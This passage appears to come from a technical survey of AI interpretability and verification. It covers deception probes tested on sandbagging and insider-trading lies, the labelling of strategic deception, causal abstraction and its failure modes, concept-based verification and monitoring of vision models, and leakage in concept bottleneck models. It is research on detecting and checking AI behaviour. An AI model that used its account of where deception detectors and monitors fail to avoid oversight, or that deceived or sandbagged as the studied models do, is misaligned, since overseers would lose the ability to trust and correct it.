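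A single linear probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. So the model has a general direction for honesty, unlike the earlier example with four points, where no linear probe could fit all the cases. But training on ordinary truths doesn't find this direction. That took labelled examples of each kind of lie, and a monitor will also face kinds that nobody has labelled.

Further training can also move the directions. In base versions of Llama, probes trained on ordinary truths detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74. In the chat versions, this fell to 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter one. A developer who checks a translation between human and model features before such training would have to check it again afterwards.

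Yoo and Skapars studied a similar failure in the smaller Llama model. They trained a deception probe on role-play and tested it on three other datasets. Two involve insider trading, where the model can lie about having used a secret tip, and the third involves *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on a test. The probe's AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on the insider trading sets and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on the test sets themselves scored between 0.87 and 0.95, so the model's activations did contain the information needed to detect deception.

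They then split the role-play activations into their 100 main directions of variation and trained probes on only some of these. When they used labelled test examples to choose the directions, about 8 to 15 came close to the best scores, though the probes' weights still came from role-play alone. They also chose directions without test examples. A language model described what each direction seemed to encode and rated how well it would generalise, and they kept the 19 with the top rating.

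| Test set | All activations | Directions chosen by description | Directions chosen with test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading (report) | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

Descriptions in human terms closed most of the gap for insider trading and a quarter of it for sandbagging. The result is useful to anyone hoping to match a model's features to human ones, but it comes from one model and one training set, and Yoo and Skapars did not test whether the model uses the directions as described.

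A probe that transfers to new subjects may still be detecting something other than lying. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. The test used 12 facts per subject and a model with 1.5 billion parameters. All the lies followed the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise it. Variety in the training data seems to help. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes trained on a single task failed on others, while training on more than 40 datasets improved transfer.

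### What to label as deception

All these scores depend on the labels being right. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that researchers yet have examples they can confidently label as *strategic deception*, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be responding to the name without trying to make Alice believe anything. To tell the difference, researchers have to test how the model's behaviour changes when the target's beliefs change.

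Role-play, the source of Yoo and Skapars's training data, is even harder to label. A prompt from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, casts the model as a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it also described its own posture and facial expression, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked several models whether such prompts were likely to come up in real use, most rated them much less plausible than prompts from real users. The question itself may have raised the suspicion, so this doesn't prove that the models had treated the scene as fiction from the start. The insider trading scenario has the same problem, because its prompt tells the model to play a trading bot called Alpha.

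A prompt can also change what a model believes. Researchers often label a statement a lie because it contradicts what the model said elsewhere. But when Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim, whereas with the MASK prompts, a request to stop role-playing almost always worked. They conclude that Gemini may have believed it was Qwen, in which case its false statement was not a lie.

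Looking for known falsehoods instead of deception makes examples easier to find, but researchers still have to decide what the model believes and whether fiction counts. They can also take labels from the model's written reasoning, where an intention to deceive is sometimes explicit. An explicit intention is sound evidence, but this method labels any deception the model doesn't write down as "honest".

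Wrong labels can even make the worse detector look better. Suppose 40 of 100 transcripts labelled "deceptive" are really role-play. A perfect detector of strategic deception gives the other 60 a high score and these 40 the same low score as the honest transcripts. Its AUROC is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A detector that responds to any false statement, including those in fiction, has an AUROC of 1.

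## Matching a network to a human-readable algorithm

*Causal abstraction* is a theory of when a short, human-readable algorithm correctly describes how a network gets from its input to its answer. In this theory, a network implements an algorithm if changing the network's internal state has the same effect on the output as changing the matching variable in the algorithm. A probe can show only that a network's activations contain a piece of information, and steering can show only that a direction affects the output.

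Matching a network to a human-readable algorithm would let people reason about a few named variables instead of billions of weights. But the match first requires a map from the network's activations to those variables, and the result depends heavily on which maps one allows.

### Swapping one value at a time

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, explain the method with a tiny network that computes "p and q". The algorithm stores p in one variable and q in another, and answers true if both are true. The network represents true as 1 and false as 0, and computes two hidden numbers and an output:

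H₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

H₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

O = H₁ + H₂ − 1.8

The network outputs true if O is above 0. This happens only for p = q = 1, where O = 0.60 + 1.28 − 1.8 = 0.08, so the network is always right.

An *interchange intervention* tests whether H₁ plays the role of p. It involves running a *base* input and a *source* input, copying one value from the source run into the base run, and letting the base run continue. Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). In the algorithm, p changes from false to true while q stays true, so the answer becomes true. In the network, H₁ changes from −0.34 to 0.60 while H₂ stays at 0.94. O is then 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, and the network still outputs false, so H₁ doesn't match p.

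*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm produce the same output. The four inputs here make 16 pairs of base and source, and only the pair above fails, so the accuracy for H₁ is 94 percent. That is less impressive than it sounds, because a network that always output false would score 75 percent.

The algorithm does fit, but not neuron by neuron. The network's weights rotate the input by 20 degrees, and rotating the hidden numbers back gives

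Y₁ = 0.94H₁ + 0.34H₂

Y₂ = −0.34H₁ + 0.94H₂

which equal p and q. Swapping Y₁ in the same example turns (0, 1) into (1, 1). Converted back into hidden numbers, this is (0.60, 1.28), so O = 0.08 and the network answers true, as it should. All 16 swaps now match.

In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so *distributed alignment search* searches for it by gradient descent. It performs many swaps and adjusts the rotation to bring the network's answers after a swap closer to the algorithm's. The network's weights stay fixed.

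Geiger and colleagues tried this on a *hierarchical equality* task, in which a network sees two pairs of objects and answers true if both pairs are equal or both are unequal. For an algorithm with one variable per pair, the search found a rotation with 100 percent accuracy. It also reached 100 percent on a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. Here the algorithm had a variable for whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". But the matching part of the network turned out to hold the identities of the two words, not the relation between them, so the perfect score did not show that the network had a feature for entailment.

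### Why an unrestricted map fits any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove what follows if it can be any one-to-one function of a layer's activations. Every algorithm that solves the task then matches every network that meets five assumptions:

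- One could list the possible inputs one after another, as with all finite texts.
- At every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
- At every layer, for each possible answer, some setting of the activations would make the network give that answer.
- The network has room for all the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

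These are mild conditions for a large network. Sutter and colleagues prove, for example, that a transformer (the usual architecture of language models) keeps all inputs distinct with probability 1 if its weights are random and rounding is ignored.

The "p and q" network shows how the proof works. We can number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4. Each input produces a different hidden state, so a map can relabel the hidden state of input 1 as (1, 1), that of input 2 as (2, 2), and so on. Either coordinate alone then identifies the input, and therefore determines the value of any variable an algorithm might compute from it.

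The next step is to copy the first coordinate from input 1 into a run on input 3. This gives (1, 3), a label that no input produces. The map must translate this label into a hidden state, and whoever builds the map can choose which one. In the original algorithm, this swap makes p false, so the answer should be false. The builder therefore picks any unused state in which H₁ + H₂ is below 1.8.

A rival algorithm computes whether p and q are equal, and answers true if they are equal and p is true. The same swap now replaces "unequal" with "equal" while p stays true, so the answer should be true, and the builder instead picks an unused state with a sum above 1.8. Both algorithms match the same network perfectly, each with a suitable map. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer, and unused states never run out because each answer has uncountably many.

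The map's builder has to know the right answer to every swap beforehand, so the map itself performs the algorithm's computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) compares the theorem to earlier arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system implements almost any computation.

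### Matches in networks that have learned nothing

The theorem shows that a map exists but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps on a hierarchical equality network with three layers of 16 neurons. They compared the identity map, which assigns variables to individual neurons, with linear maps and with non-linear maps computed by a reversible neural network. The identity map generally did worst. With linear maps, accuracy for the two-variable algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, which seemed to reveal where the network keeps the two equalities in an accessible form. With non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so this pattern disappeared.

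The non-linear maps also scored over 80 percent on networks with random weights. Such networks can't do the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

The results for language models were more extreme. In *indirect object identification*, a model reads, for example, that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which represents whether the giver was named first or second. Sutter and colleagues tested four open language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learned the task during training. But with random weights, all four matched the algorithm perfectly under a non-linear map. The two smaller models could also be aligned after full training, though less accurately.

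Sutter and colleagues then followed the largest of these models through training. It began to master the task after about 3,000 steps, yet an eight-layer non-linear map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's. Restricting the maps to linear ones therefore makes a high score depend on what the model has learned, though not entirely. The linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

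### Several algorithms for one network

Perhaps the clearest experiment is one where the researchers knew which algorithm the network was running. Let a, b and c each stand for whether two vectors are equal. The formulas "(a and b) or (b and c)" and "b and (a or c)" always give the same answer, but through different intermediate steps. Sutter and colleagues trained a network to follow the steps of the longer formula. They performed swaps during training and corrected the network when its answer differed from the algorithm's.

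Linear maps gave a perfect score to the longer formula and about 75 percent to the shorter one. In a network trained on the shorter formula instead, that formula scored perfectly and the longer one scored about 65 percent. With non-linear maps, the two formulas scored almost the same in both networks, so a researcher could not have used those scores to tell which steps the network followed.

Sutter and colleagues also cite Méloux and colleagues (2025), who showed that several algorithms can match the same network, and that one algorithm can match different parts of it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the maps between a given network and a given algorithm are not unique. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), even exact agreement under interventions doesn't determine where in the network each variable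 is located.

This is harmless for someone who only wants to predict the network's answers, since the two formulas always agree, but it matters to anyone who wants to monitor or edit an intermediate step. Suppose an engineer builds an alarm that goes off when the network's value for "b and c" is true. If the network instead computes "b and (a or c)", it never computes "b and c", and the alarm responds to a quantity that is in the map but not in the network.

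### What a linear map takes for granted

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Researchers who allow only linear maps rely on the linear representation hypothesis, and may miss an algorithm whose variables the network encodes non-linearly. But if they allow any map, they will always find a match, so a match isn't evidence that the network implements the algorithm. For maps in between, nobody has a principled way to trade accuracy against complexity, and the same problem arises in choosing probes.

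If the network encodes the algorithm's variables linearly, high accuracy on swaps is evidence that it implements the algorithm. Swaps can't easily establish that the encoding is linear, because one has to choose a class of maps before performing a swap. In the Pythia experiments, the linear maps followed the model's performance much more closely than the non-linear ones did. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to believe that the encoding is linear, but that they can't turn the intuition into an argument.

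The other evidence is mixed. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks, studied by Csordás and colleagues, that learn to repeat a sequence of symbols. These networks store each symbol in the direction of a vector and its position in the sequence in the vector's order of magnitude, so no rotation can separate the two. Researchers have also found that language models place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. Whether these findings count against the hypothesis depends on how it is stated, since a looser version lets a feature occupy several dimensions as long as features still add and scale.

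Geiger, Harding and Icard write that they know of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. This is weaker evidence for linear representation than it seems because, as they acknowledge, the many researchers who located variables in such models assumed that a linear map would find them.

### Trying the map on new inputs

An obvious objection to the theorem is that it only proves that the map exists. It doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data, or that the map would work on inputs outside those data. Sutter and colleagues make this point themselves and describe their construction as an extreme form of overfitting.

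Some of their experiments support the reply. One candidate algorithm for hierarchical equality copies the first object and does everything else in one step. All three kinds of map scored about 50 percent on it, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists. When the researchers cut the training set from 1.28 million examples to 1,000, the non-linear map scored over 99 percent on those examples, so it could memorise a small set but not learn the general map.

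The choice of test inputs also made a large difference for Pythia. In the main experiments, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested on entirely different names, the non-linear map no longer matched the random model but still matched the trained model perfectly. The linear map also matched the trained model reasonably well. Testing on new names therefore distinguished the model that had learned the task from the one that hadn't.

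Testing on new inputs doesn't always help, though. In the equality and "a, b and c" tasks, the test inputs were freshly drawn vectors, and non-linear maps still matched untrained networks and rival algorithms. A useful test needs inputs on which the map's shortcut fails, so a researcher needs some idea of what that shortcut is to design one.

Geiger, Harding and Icard give generalisation a larger role. They accept that with unrestricted maps, any such network implements any algorithm for its task, in the minimal sense that someone who had the map could control the network through the algorithm's variables. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the system will do in new circumstances. If a child who can compare pairs of shapes and faces has learned a general rule, the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which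 variables located with linear maps helped to predict how language models behave on variants of a task. For example, if the task is to judge whether a price lies between two numbers, the variants could give the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

They add that Sutter and colleagues found the required maps strikingly hard to learn, which is true of the algorithm that copies the first object but not of most of the others.

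Geiger, Harding and Icard's reply is a sensible standard for explanations, but a safety guarantee based on it replaces the linear assumption with the assumption that the map will keep working on untested inputs, where people most need the guarantee. They also expect the right restriction on maps to vary between kinds of system and between tasks, so a check on one model may not justify using the same restriction on another.

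### How a linear map can invent a variable

Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that correctly writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. They add a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect what the model does.

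Some made-up numbers show how a linear map can nevertheless make gender appear to control the verb. Let the extra neuron g be −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman". Let n be the number that decides the verb, with "are" for values above 0, so that n = −1 for both of these subjects. Now describe the state by u = g and v = n − 2g, which is an invertible linear map. "The man" has u = −1 and v = 1. Copy u = 1 from "the woman", leave v alone and convert back:

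n = v + 2u = 1 + 2 = 3

The model now writes "are" after "the man". Only the map links gender to the verb, although the swap seems to show a rule that women take plural verbs.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*. The map combines a direction that distinguishes inputs with one that affects the output, though the model itself never connects them. They prove that such a linear map exists whenever a network has both directions and the groups of inputs are compact and far enough apart. A similar theorem holds for pure rotations under stricter conditions.

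They then found the false gender rule in a real model, Pythia-1b, using a rotation followed by a linear change to just two dimensions. Nobody would take that rule seriously, but their other main example is harder to dismiss. To add 27 and 64, a person carries a one and gets 91. If a model has a variable for the carry, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer to 81. A benchmark for interpretability methods treats this variable as plausible, though rotations alone had failed to find it in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The slightly more flexible maps did find it. But when the researchers deleted the two dimensions involved, the model's accuracy at two-digit addition only fell from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. The model could steer its answer through these dimensions but hardly needed them to add. (Models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part, so this is strong evidence and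 not proof.)

The angle between directions offers a further check. When the same kind of map located the model's real feature for singular and plural subjects, the direction that distinguished them could also steer the verb. For the gender rule and the carry, the distinguishing and steering directions were at right angles. However, Sutter, Yao and colleagues treat right angles as only one sign of a parasite, and concede that it is hard to define when two directions in a network are causally independent. In the gender example, they could also rely on knowing that a subject's gender has nothing to do with whether its verb is plural. People have no such knowledge about network features for which they have no concept.

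## Verifying a vision model against a specification written in concepts

Tests of causal abstraction cover only the pairs of inputs that someone tries. *Formal verification* is the attempt to prove that a network behaves in a certain way on every input in some region. For example, a verifier can prove that a network keeps its label for one photograph as long as no pixel changes by more than 1 percent. That property is easy to write down because it is about pixels. "The image shows a truck" is much harder to write down, since trucks come in many shapes and colours and can appear anywhere in a picture. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, discuss a car that has to brake at stop signs. They point out that anyone who could define a stop sign in pixels could program a detector from the definition and would not need machine learning.

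Mangal and colleagues write the specification in concepts instead, and use a second model to measure how strongly each concept is present.

### A language for rules about concepts

Their language has two kinds of basic statement. The statement predict(truck) means that the tested model labels the image a truck, and wheels > ears means that wheels are more strongly present in the image than ears. "And", "or" and "not" combine these into rules such as

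predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears

A model that satisfies this rule never calls an image a truck when ears are at least as prominent as wheels. Mangal and colleagues see such rules as formal explanations, because they can be used to check that the model predicts "truck" for the right reasons. A rule can also start from the concepts and constrain the prediction. For example, the model must answer "car" or "truck" if an image has wheels and metal but no ears. The language has no basic statement for "has wheels", so it defines this as wheels being stronger than every concept on a list, usually of concepts irrelevant to the image.

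A function called *rep* defines "more strongly present." It takes an image and returns a number for each concept, and wheels > ears is true of the image if the number for wheels is higher. A model satisfies a rule relative to a rep and a set of images B if the rule is true of every image in B. The definition allows any rep, even one that swaps the numbers for wheels and ears.

### Taking concept directions from CLIP

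Mangal and colleagues build rep from CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and training brings the representation of each image close to that of its caption. The measure of closeness is *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for two that point in opposite directions. To find a direction for "metallic" without labelling any images by hand, the researchers put the word into dozens of captions, such as "a photo of a metallic object", and average the text encoder's outputs. The strength of "metallic" in an image is the cosine similarity between this direction and the image's representation.

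The tested model's representations need to be translated into CLIP's. In *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) ran the same photographs through both models, giving a representation w from the tested model and another from CLIP for each photograph. They fitted a matrix M and a list of constants d so that Mw + d came as close as possible to CLIP's representation. They used only maps of this form, called *affine*, because more flexible maps might change what the representation means.

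For many pairs of models, the R² of the map was above 0.6. The translated representations also worked with CLIP's text directions, although the vision models had never trained on text. Some of these models had learned only from unlabelled photographs, yet they sorted images into 17 broad categories, such as insects and carnivores, with 85 percent accuracy. Most of the models were better than CLIP at recognising colours, but they barely beat chance on handwritten digits. Maps out of CLIP worked less well than maps into it, which Moayeri and colleagues attribute mainly to CLIP's representations having fewer dimensions.

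### Reducing the proof to the last layer

An image classifier consists of an encoder, which turns the image into a representation w, and a *head*, which turns w into a score for each class. Mangal and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that the whole model satisfies a rule on the images B if and only if the head satisfies it on the representations of those images. This holds because the predicted class and the concept strengths both depend on the image only through w (rep computes the strengths by applying the map to w). Each basic statement is therefore true of an image exactly when it is true of the image's representation, and combining statements with "and", "or" and "not" preserves this. The verifier can then ignore the pixels and both image encoders.

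In their case study the head is a single linear layer, so a solver can look for counterexamples using only linear constraints. For the rule about trucks, it searches for a w that meets four conditions:

- Each activation in w lies within a chosen range.
- The score for "truck" is at least as high as every other score.
- z = Mw + d.
- ears·z > wheels·z + ε, where "ears" and "wheels" are the concept directions, scaled to length 1.

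Cosine similarity also divides by the length of z, but that length is the same on both sides and cancels. The solver maximizes ε. If the maximum is zero or less, the rule holds for every w in the ranges. Otherwise, the solver returns the worst violation. Each search took at most a few seconds.

A made-up model with two activations shows how the result depends on the map. Suppose the model predicts "truck" when w₁ ≥ w₂, with w₁ between 1 and 3 and w₂ between 0 and 2. Let the wheels direction be (0.8, 0.6) and the ears direction (0, 1), and suppose the map leaves w unchanged. Wheels then exceed ears by 0.8w₁ − 0.4w₂. This is at least 0.4 whenever the model predicts "truck", so the rule is proved for infinitely many points. Now suppose the vision model stays the same but the fitted map adds 2 to the second number. The difference falls by 0.8 everywhere, and at (1, 1) it is −0.4, so the solver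 reports a violation.

### What the solver found

The case study uses RIVAL10, a set of 26,000 photographs in ten classes, which people have labelled for 18 attributes. Mangal and colleagues counted an attribute as relevant to a class if more than 70 percent of the class's training images had it. Trucks have six relevant attributes: wheels, text, metallic, rectangular, long and tall. Pairing each of these with the 12 irrelevant attributes gives 72 comparisons that should hold for trucks, such as wheels > wings. The ten classes together give 522 comparisons. The tested network, ResNet18, classifies 96.73 percent of the test images correctly. Its map to CLIP has an R² of 0.786 on test images.

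They first measured how often each comparison held on the test photographs. For trucks, the rates were consistently high except for comparisons involving text. They then tried to prove only rules whose comparisons held on more than 95 percent of the training images.

They also restricted verification to a box around the representations of familiar images, because most possible inputs are meaningless noise, on which the rules usually fail. For trucks, the box keeps each of the 512 activations between its lowest and highest values on images that the model classifies as trucks.

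Most checks found violations, which varied in size. In the truck box, rectangular > patterned came closest to holding, while wheels > colored-eyes had a large violation. Violations were smaller when the box was based only on correctly labelled images, and smaller still when the researchers grouped images with similar activation patterns, which gave 11 boxes for trucks and 10 for cars. Different boxes satisfied different rules. Three boxes satisfied every rule, but only because each contained a single valid input. When CLIP was the classifier, the solver found a counterexample to every rule, even in boxes that extended only a quarter of a standard deviation from the average image of the class.

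Some of these violations may be harmless, because a box contains many points that no photograph produces. If two activations each range from 0 to 1 but are never high together, the box still includes the point where both are 1. A proof for the whole box would cover the real images in it, but a counterexample may not correspond to any image. Mangal and colleagues found that such points often caused the violations. They conclude that proofs are possible for networks of this size but the properties hold only in small regions.

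### From CLIP's directions to real wheels

Mangal and colleagues state that their verification is sound only with respect to rep. A proof of wheels > ears is about two directions in CLIP's space. It applies to trucks on the road only if CLIP's directions match the human concepts, the map translates the tested model correctly, and real images fall inside the box.

The evidence that the directions match human concepts is statistical, and the check on test photographs is coarse. The expected comparisons depend only on the class, so a "wheels" direction that responded to trucks in general would pass. The rule would then mean little more than that images the model classifies as trucks also resemble trucks in CLIP's representation. Moayeri and colleagues checked the directions more directly by comparing concept strengths with the human attribute labels in RIVAL10. Using translated representations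 from a related network, ResNet-50, they got an AUROC of 0.8, which includes errors from both the directions and the map. They also found that CLIP's text encoder often fails to capture negation, so a caption such as "not metallic" is a poor way to define a concept.

The evidence for the map is statistical too. An R² of 0.786 leaves 21 percent of the variance unexplained, and it measures average fit over real photographs. The solver, however, searches the box for the worst point, which may be far from any image used to fit the map.

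There is no exact description of the set of realistic images, which Mangal and colleagues call an unsolved problem. Their boxes approximate this set, so a new photograph of a truck can fall outside all of them, in which case the proofs don't apply to it.

### When the tested model misreads the image

In the case study, CLIP correctly labels one photograph as a plane, but ResNet18 labels it a ship. CLIP's classifier also labels it a ship when given ResNet18's representation after it has passed through the map. Mangal and colleagues treat this as evidence that the two representation spaces are not faithfully aligned, since a faithful map would reproduce CLIP's own representation of every image.

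Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, interpret the same pattern differently. They assume that the map is good and conclude that ResNet18's encoder made the mistake. Of the 145 errors that ResNet18 made but CLIP did not, their method attributed 61 to the encoder and 84 to the head. They tested the method by deliberately damaging the network. When they randomized the weights throughout the encoder, the method attributed 91 percent of the errors to the encoder. But when they damaged only one block of the encoder, it attributed 72 percent of the errors to the head. So it is hard to be sure whether the encoder or the map caused the plane to be mistaken for a ship.

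If the encoder is at fault, verification has a more basic problem, because rep measures concepts in the tested model's own representation. Suppose a driving model has to brake whenever "pedestrian" is stronger than each of a list of other concepts. Its encoder gives a street with a pedestrian in dark clothes the same representation as an empty street, so rep gives both streets the same strength for "pedestrian". If that strength is too low to trigger the rule, the model can drive on and still satisfy it. Theorem 1 still holds, but its proof depends on rep using only the representation, and for the same reason rep can't detect what the encoder has missed.

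Measuring concepts with CLIP's own image encoder would avoid this, and the language allows it. But the solver would then have to reason about that encoder and the whole vision model together, which Mangal and colleagues consider a major obstacle to scaling.

### A second network that defines the predicate

Xie and colleagues do reason about two whole networks, in an approach they call *neuro-symbolic verification*. They train a *specification network* g for a single task, such as detecting stop signs, and require of the driving network f that

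if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate

The solver represents every neuron of both networks as constraints and searches for an image x that breaks the rule. Because g works from the image itself, it may detect a sign that f's encoder misses, and the solver can then find the failure.

This kind of verification requires very small networks. Xie and colleagues used networks with one to three hidden layers of 5 to 35 neurons each, and their traffic sign images were 16 by 16 pixels. The solver proved a rule of the form "if g detects this class, f outputs it" for every traffic sign network. For handwritten digits, it found counterexamples in every case except one, where it timed out. Xie and colleagues think the low resolution of the traffic signs explains the successful proofs. Such a rule is also trivially true if g never detects the class, so someone has to test g separately.

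They recommend training g on different data from f, preferably with a different architecture, so that the two don't share systematic errors. If a sticker on a stop sign fools both networks, the condition is false and the proof still succeeds. They also suggest restricting proofs to realistic images by using a network trained to reproduce its input, since a large reproduction error suggests that an image is unlike the training data. This could describe realistic images better than a box does, but it adds another learned network that people have to trust.

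### From proofs to monitoring and explanations

Hu and colleagues also use the map to monitor a model while it runs. Comparing every pair of the 18 attributes gives 324 results per image, and the monitor checks whether their pattern looks more like those from past successes or past failures. It needs only the map at runtime, which takes much less computation than running CLIP. The monitor flagged 67.8 percent of images altered by one common type of adversarial attack, which makes a small change designed to fool the network, and correctly passed 79.2 percent of unaltered images.

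The results for ordinary mistakes are hard to interpret. The reported detection rate is at least 50 percent for every class but only 16.3 percent overall, so the overall figure must come from a different calculation. CLIP's own accuracy was only 14.8 percent on images with altered brightness, which is a serious weakness in a source of concepts for cars, because they have to drive in changing light.

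In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (May 2026), Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues used the map to find which concepts a prediction depends on. An *abductive explanation* is a minimal set of concepts that is enough to preserve the prediction when the others are erased. For some photographs of ships, "harbour" alone was enough. A *contrastive explanation* is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction. To test a set, they translated the representation into CLIP's space, erased concepts there, translated the result back with a second fitted map and ran the head on it.

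By definition, an abductive explanation must preserve the prediction no matter which of the other concepts are erased. A vocabulary of 300 concepts has far too many combinations to test, so Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never turns the model away from its original prediction. Under that assumption, a single test with all the other concepts erased is enough. When they restored random concepts, the prediction survived in 52.5 to 99.1 percent of cases, depending on the model and the class, so the evidence that these explanations meet the definition is only statistical. They prove that contrastive explanations don't need the assumption.

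Canizales and colleagues also measured how much information about a concept remains after translating back from CLIP's space. A probe for wheels scored 0.92 on the original representation. After they erased "wheels" in CLIP's space and translated back, it still scored 0.79. Erasing "ears" instead gave 0.84, so erasing the right concept lowered the score by only 0.05 more. In another network, VGG19, translating to CLIP's space and back without erasing anything reduced a score for horns from 0.99 to 0.44. VGG19's explanations also contained the most irrelevant concepts. They suggest that this may be due to the map rather than the way VGG19 makes its predictions.

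### Is a learned specification different from any other?

Mangal and colleagues expect experts to supply the properties, as in all work on verification. This suggests a good defence of their approach, since every formal verification relies on a specification it can't check. Suppose someone proves that a sorting program always outputs numbers in increasing order. A program that always outputs an empty list also meets that specification, because it doesn't require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. The remedy is to correct the specification, and proofs about programs are still useful. Similarly, a proof relative to rep is a real proof, and rep is at least an explicit function that people can test and replace. Because each search takes only seconds, developers can repeat the proofs whenever a better model than CLIP appears. Mangal and colleagues expect such models to improve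 with size, and they would not attempt to verify concepts that CLIP represents badly.

But a programmer can find the mistake in the sorting specification by reading it. In the case study, the matrix M alone has 512 × 512 = 262,144 entries, and no one can tell by reading them whether the concept labeled "wheels" represents wheels. People can only test rep on examples, and formal verification was attractive mainly because it covered more than a finite set of examples.

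Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators, or certification bodies such as Germany's TÜV, could supply specification networks. Experts could then test one network thoroughly, instead of each developer having to test its own. But if that network failed to recognise a stop sign, the sign would be missing from the requirements for every car certified against it.

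## When named concepts take on unintended meanings

Mangal and colleagues read concepts from a finished network using a second one. A *concept bottleneck model* (CBM) has the concepts built in. Its first part, the *concept extractor*, turns an image into scores for a short list of named concepts. Its second part computes the output from those scores alone, usually as a weighted sum. MIT's *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* (2026) describes a model that looks for "yellow legs" and "blue wings" before it identifies a barn swallow.

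Suppose a model of this kind examines moles. It computes 3 × "clustered brown dots" + 2 × "variegated pigmentation" − 2.5 and flags a melanoma if the result is above 0. With scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the result is 0.4, so it flags the mole. A doctor can see that the high score for dots caused the flag. If the doctor finds no dots in the picture, they can set that score to 0, and the result falls to −2.3.

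The design guarantees that the output depends only on the scores. The doctor's correction makes sense only if each score depends only on the concept it is named after, which the design doesn't guarantee.

### Scores that carry extra information

*Leakage* occurs when a concept's score also contains information about something else. In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato and colleagues discuss an example from Havasi and colleagues, in which a model has to tell cats from dogs using only "tail" and "fur". Nearly all cats and dogs have both, so the task should be impossible. But the scores are continuous, so if the extractor gives cats 0.98 for "fur" and dogs 0.93, the part of the model that predicts the label can separate them perfectly, while a person would read both scores as "has fur". If someone corrected a dog's "fur" score to 1, the model would classify the dog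 as a cat.

Concepts can take on unintended meanings even when they are labelled for training. In one experiment that Marconato and colleagues describe, an extractor learned shape and size from completely labelled images, each with a white shape in the centre of a black background. The researchers then froze the extractor, moved the shapes towards the edges and trained a classifier to predict from the two concepts whether a shape was nearer the top right or the bottom left corner. The classifier did better than chance, even though shape and size have no bearing on the answer.

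They measure leakage as the gain in average log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer) over the best guess that ignores the concepts. If half the shapes are near each corner, the best guess scores ln 0.5 = −0.693. If the leaked information lets a classifier assign 75 percent probability to one corner and be right 75 percent of the time, it scores 0.75 × ln 0.75 + 0.25 × ln 0.25 = −0.562, so the leakage is 0.131. The maximum here is 0.693, reached when "shape" and "size" reveal the corner completely.

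### Twenty-seven ways to obey one rule

Labelling every concept in every image is expensive, so researchers often label only the correct output and supply the rule that connects it to the concepts. They hope the rule will force the concepts to take on their intended meanings. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) studies how this fails through *reasoning shortcuts*, which are solutions that fit the outputs as well as possible but use concepts with the wrong meanings.

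Their main example is a car whose rule is to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise to go. The table shows the intended way to report the four possible situations, along with two shortcuts.

| True situation | Right action | Intended report | First shortcut | Second shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Pedestrian | Red light | Red light |
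| Red light only | Stop | Red light | Red light | Pedestrian |
| Both | Stop | Both | Red light | Both |

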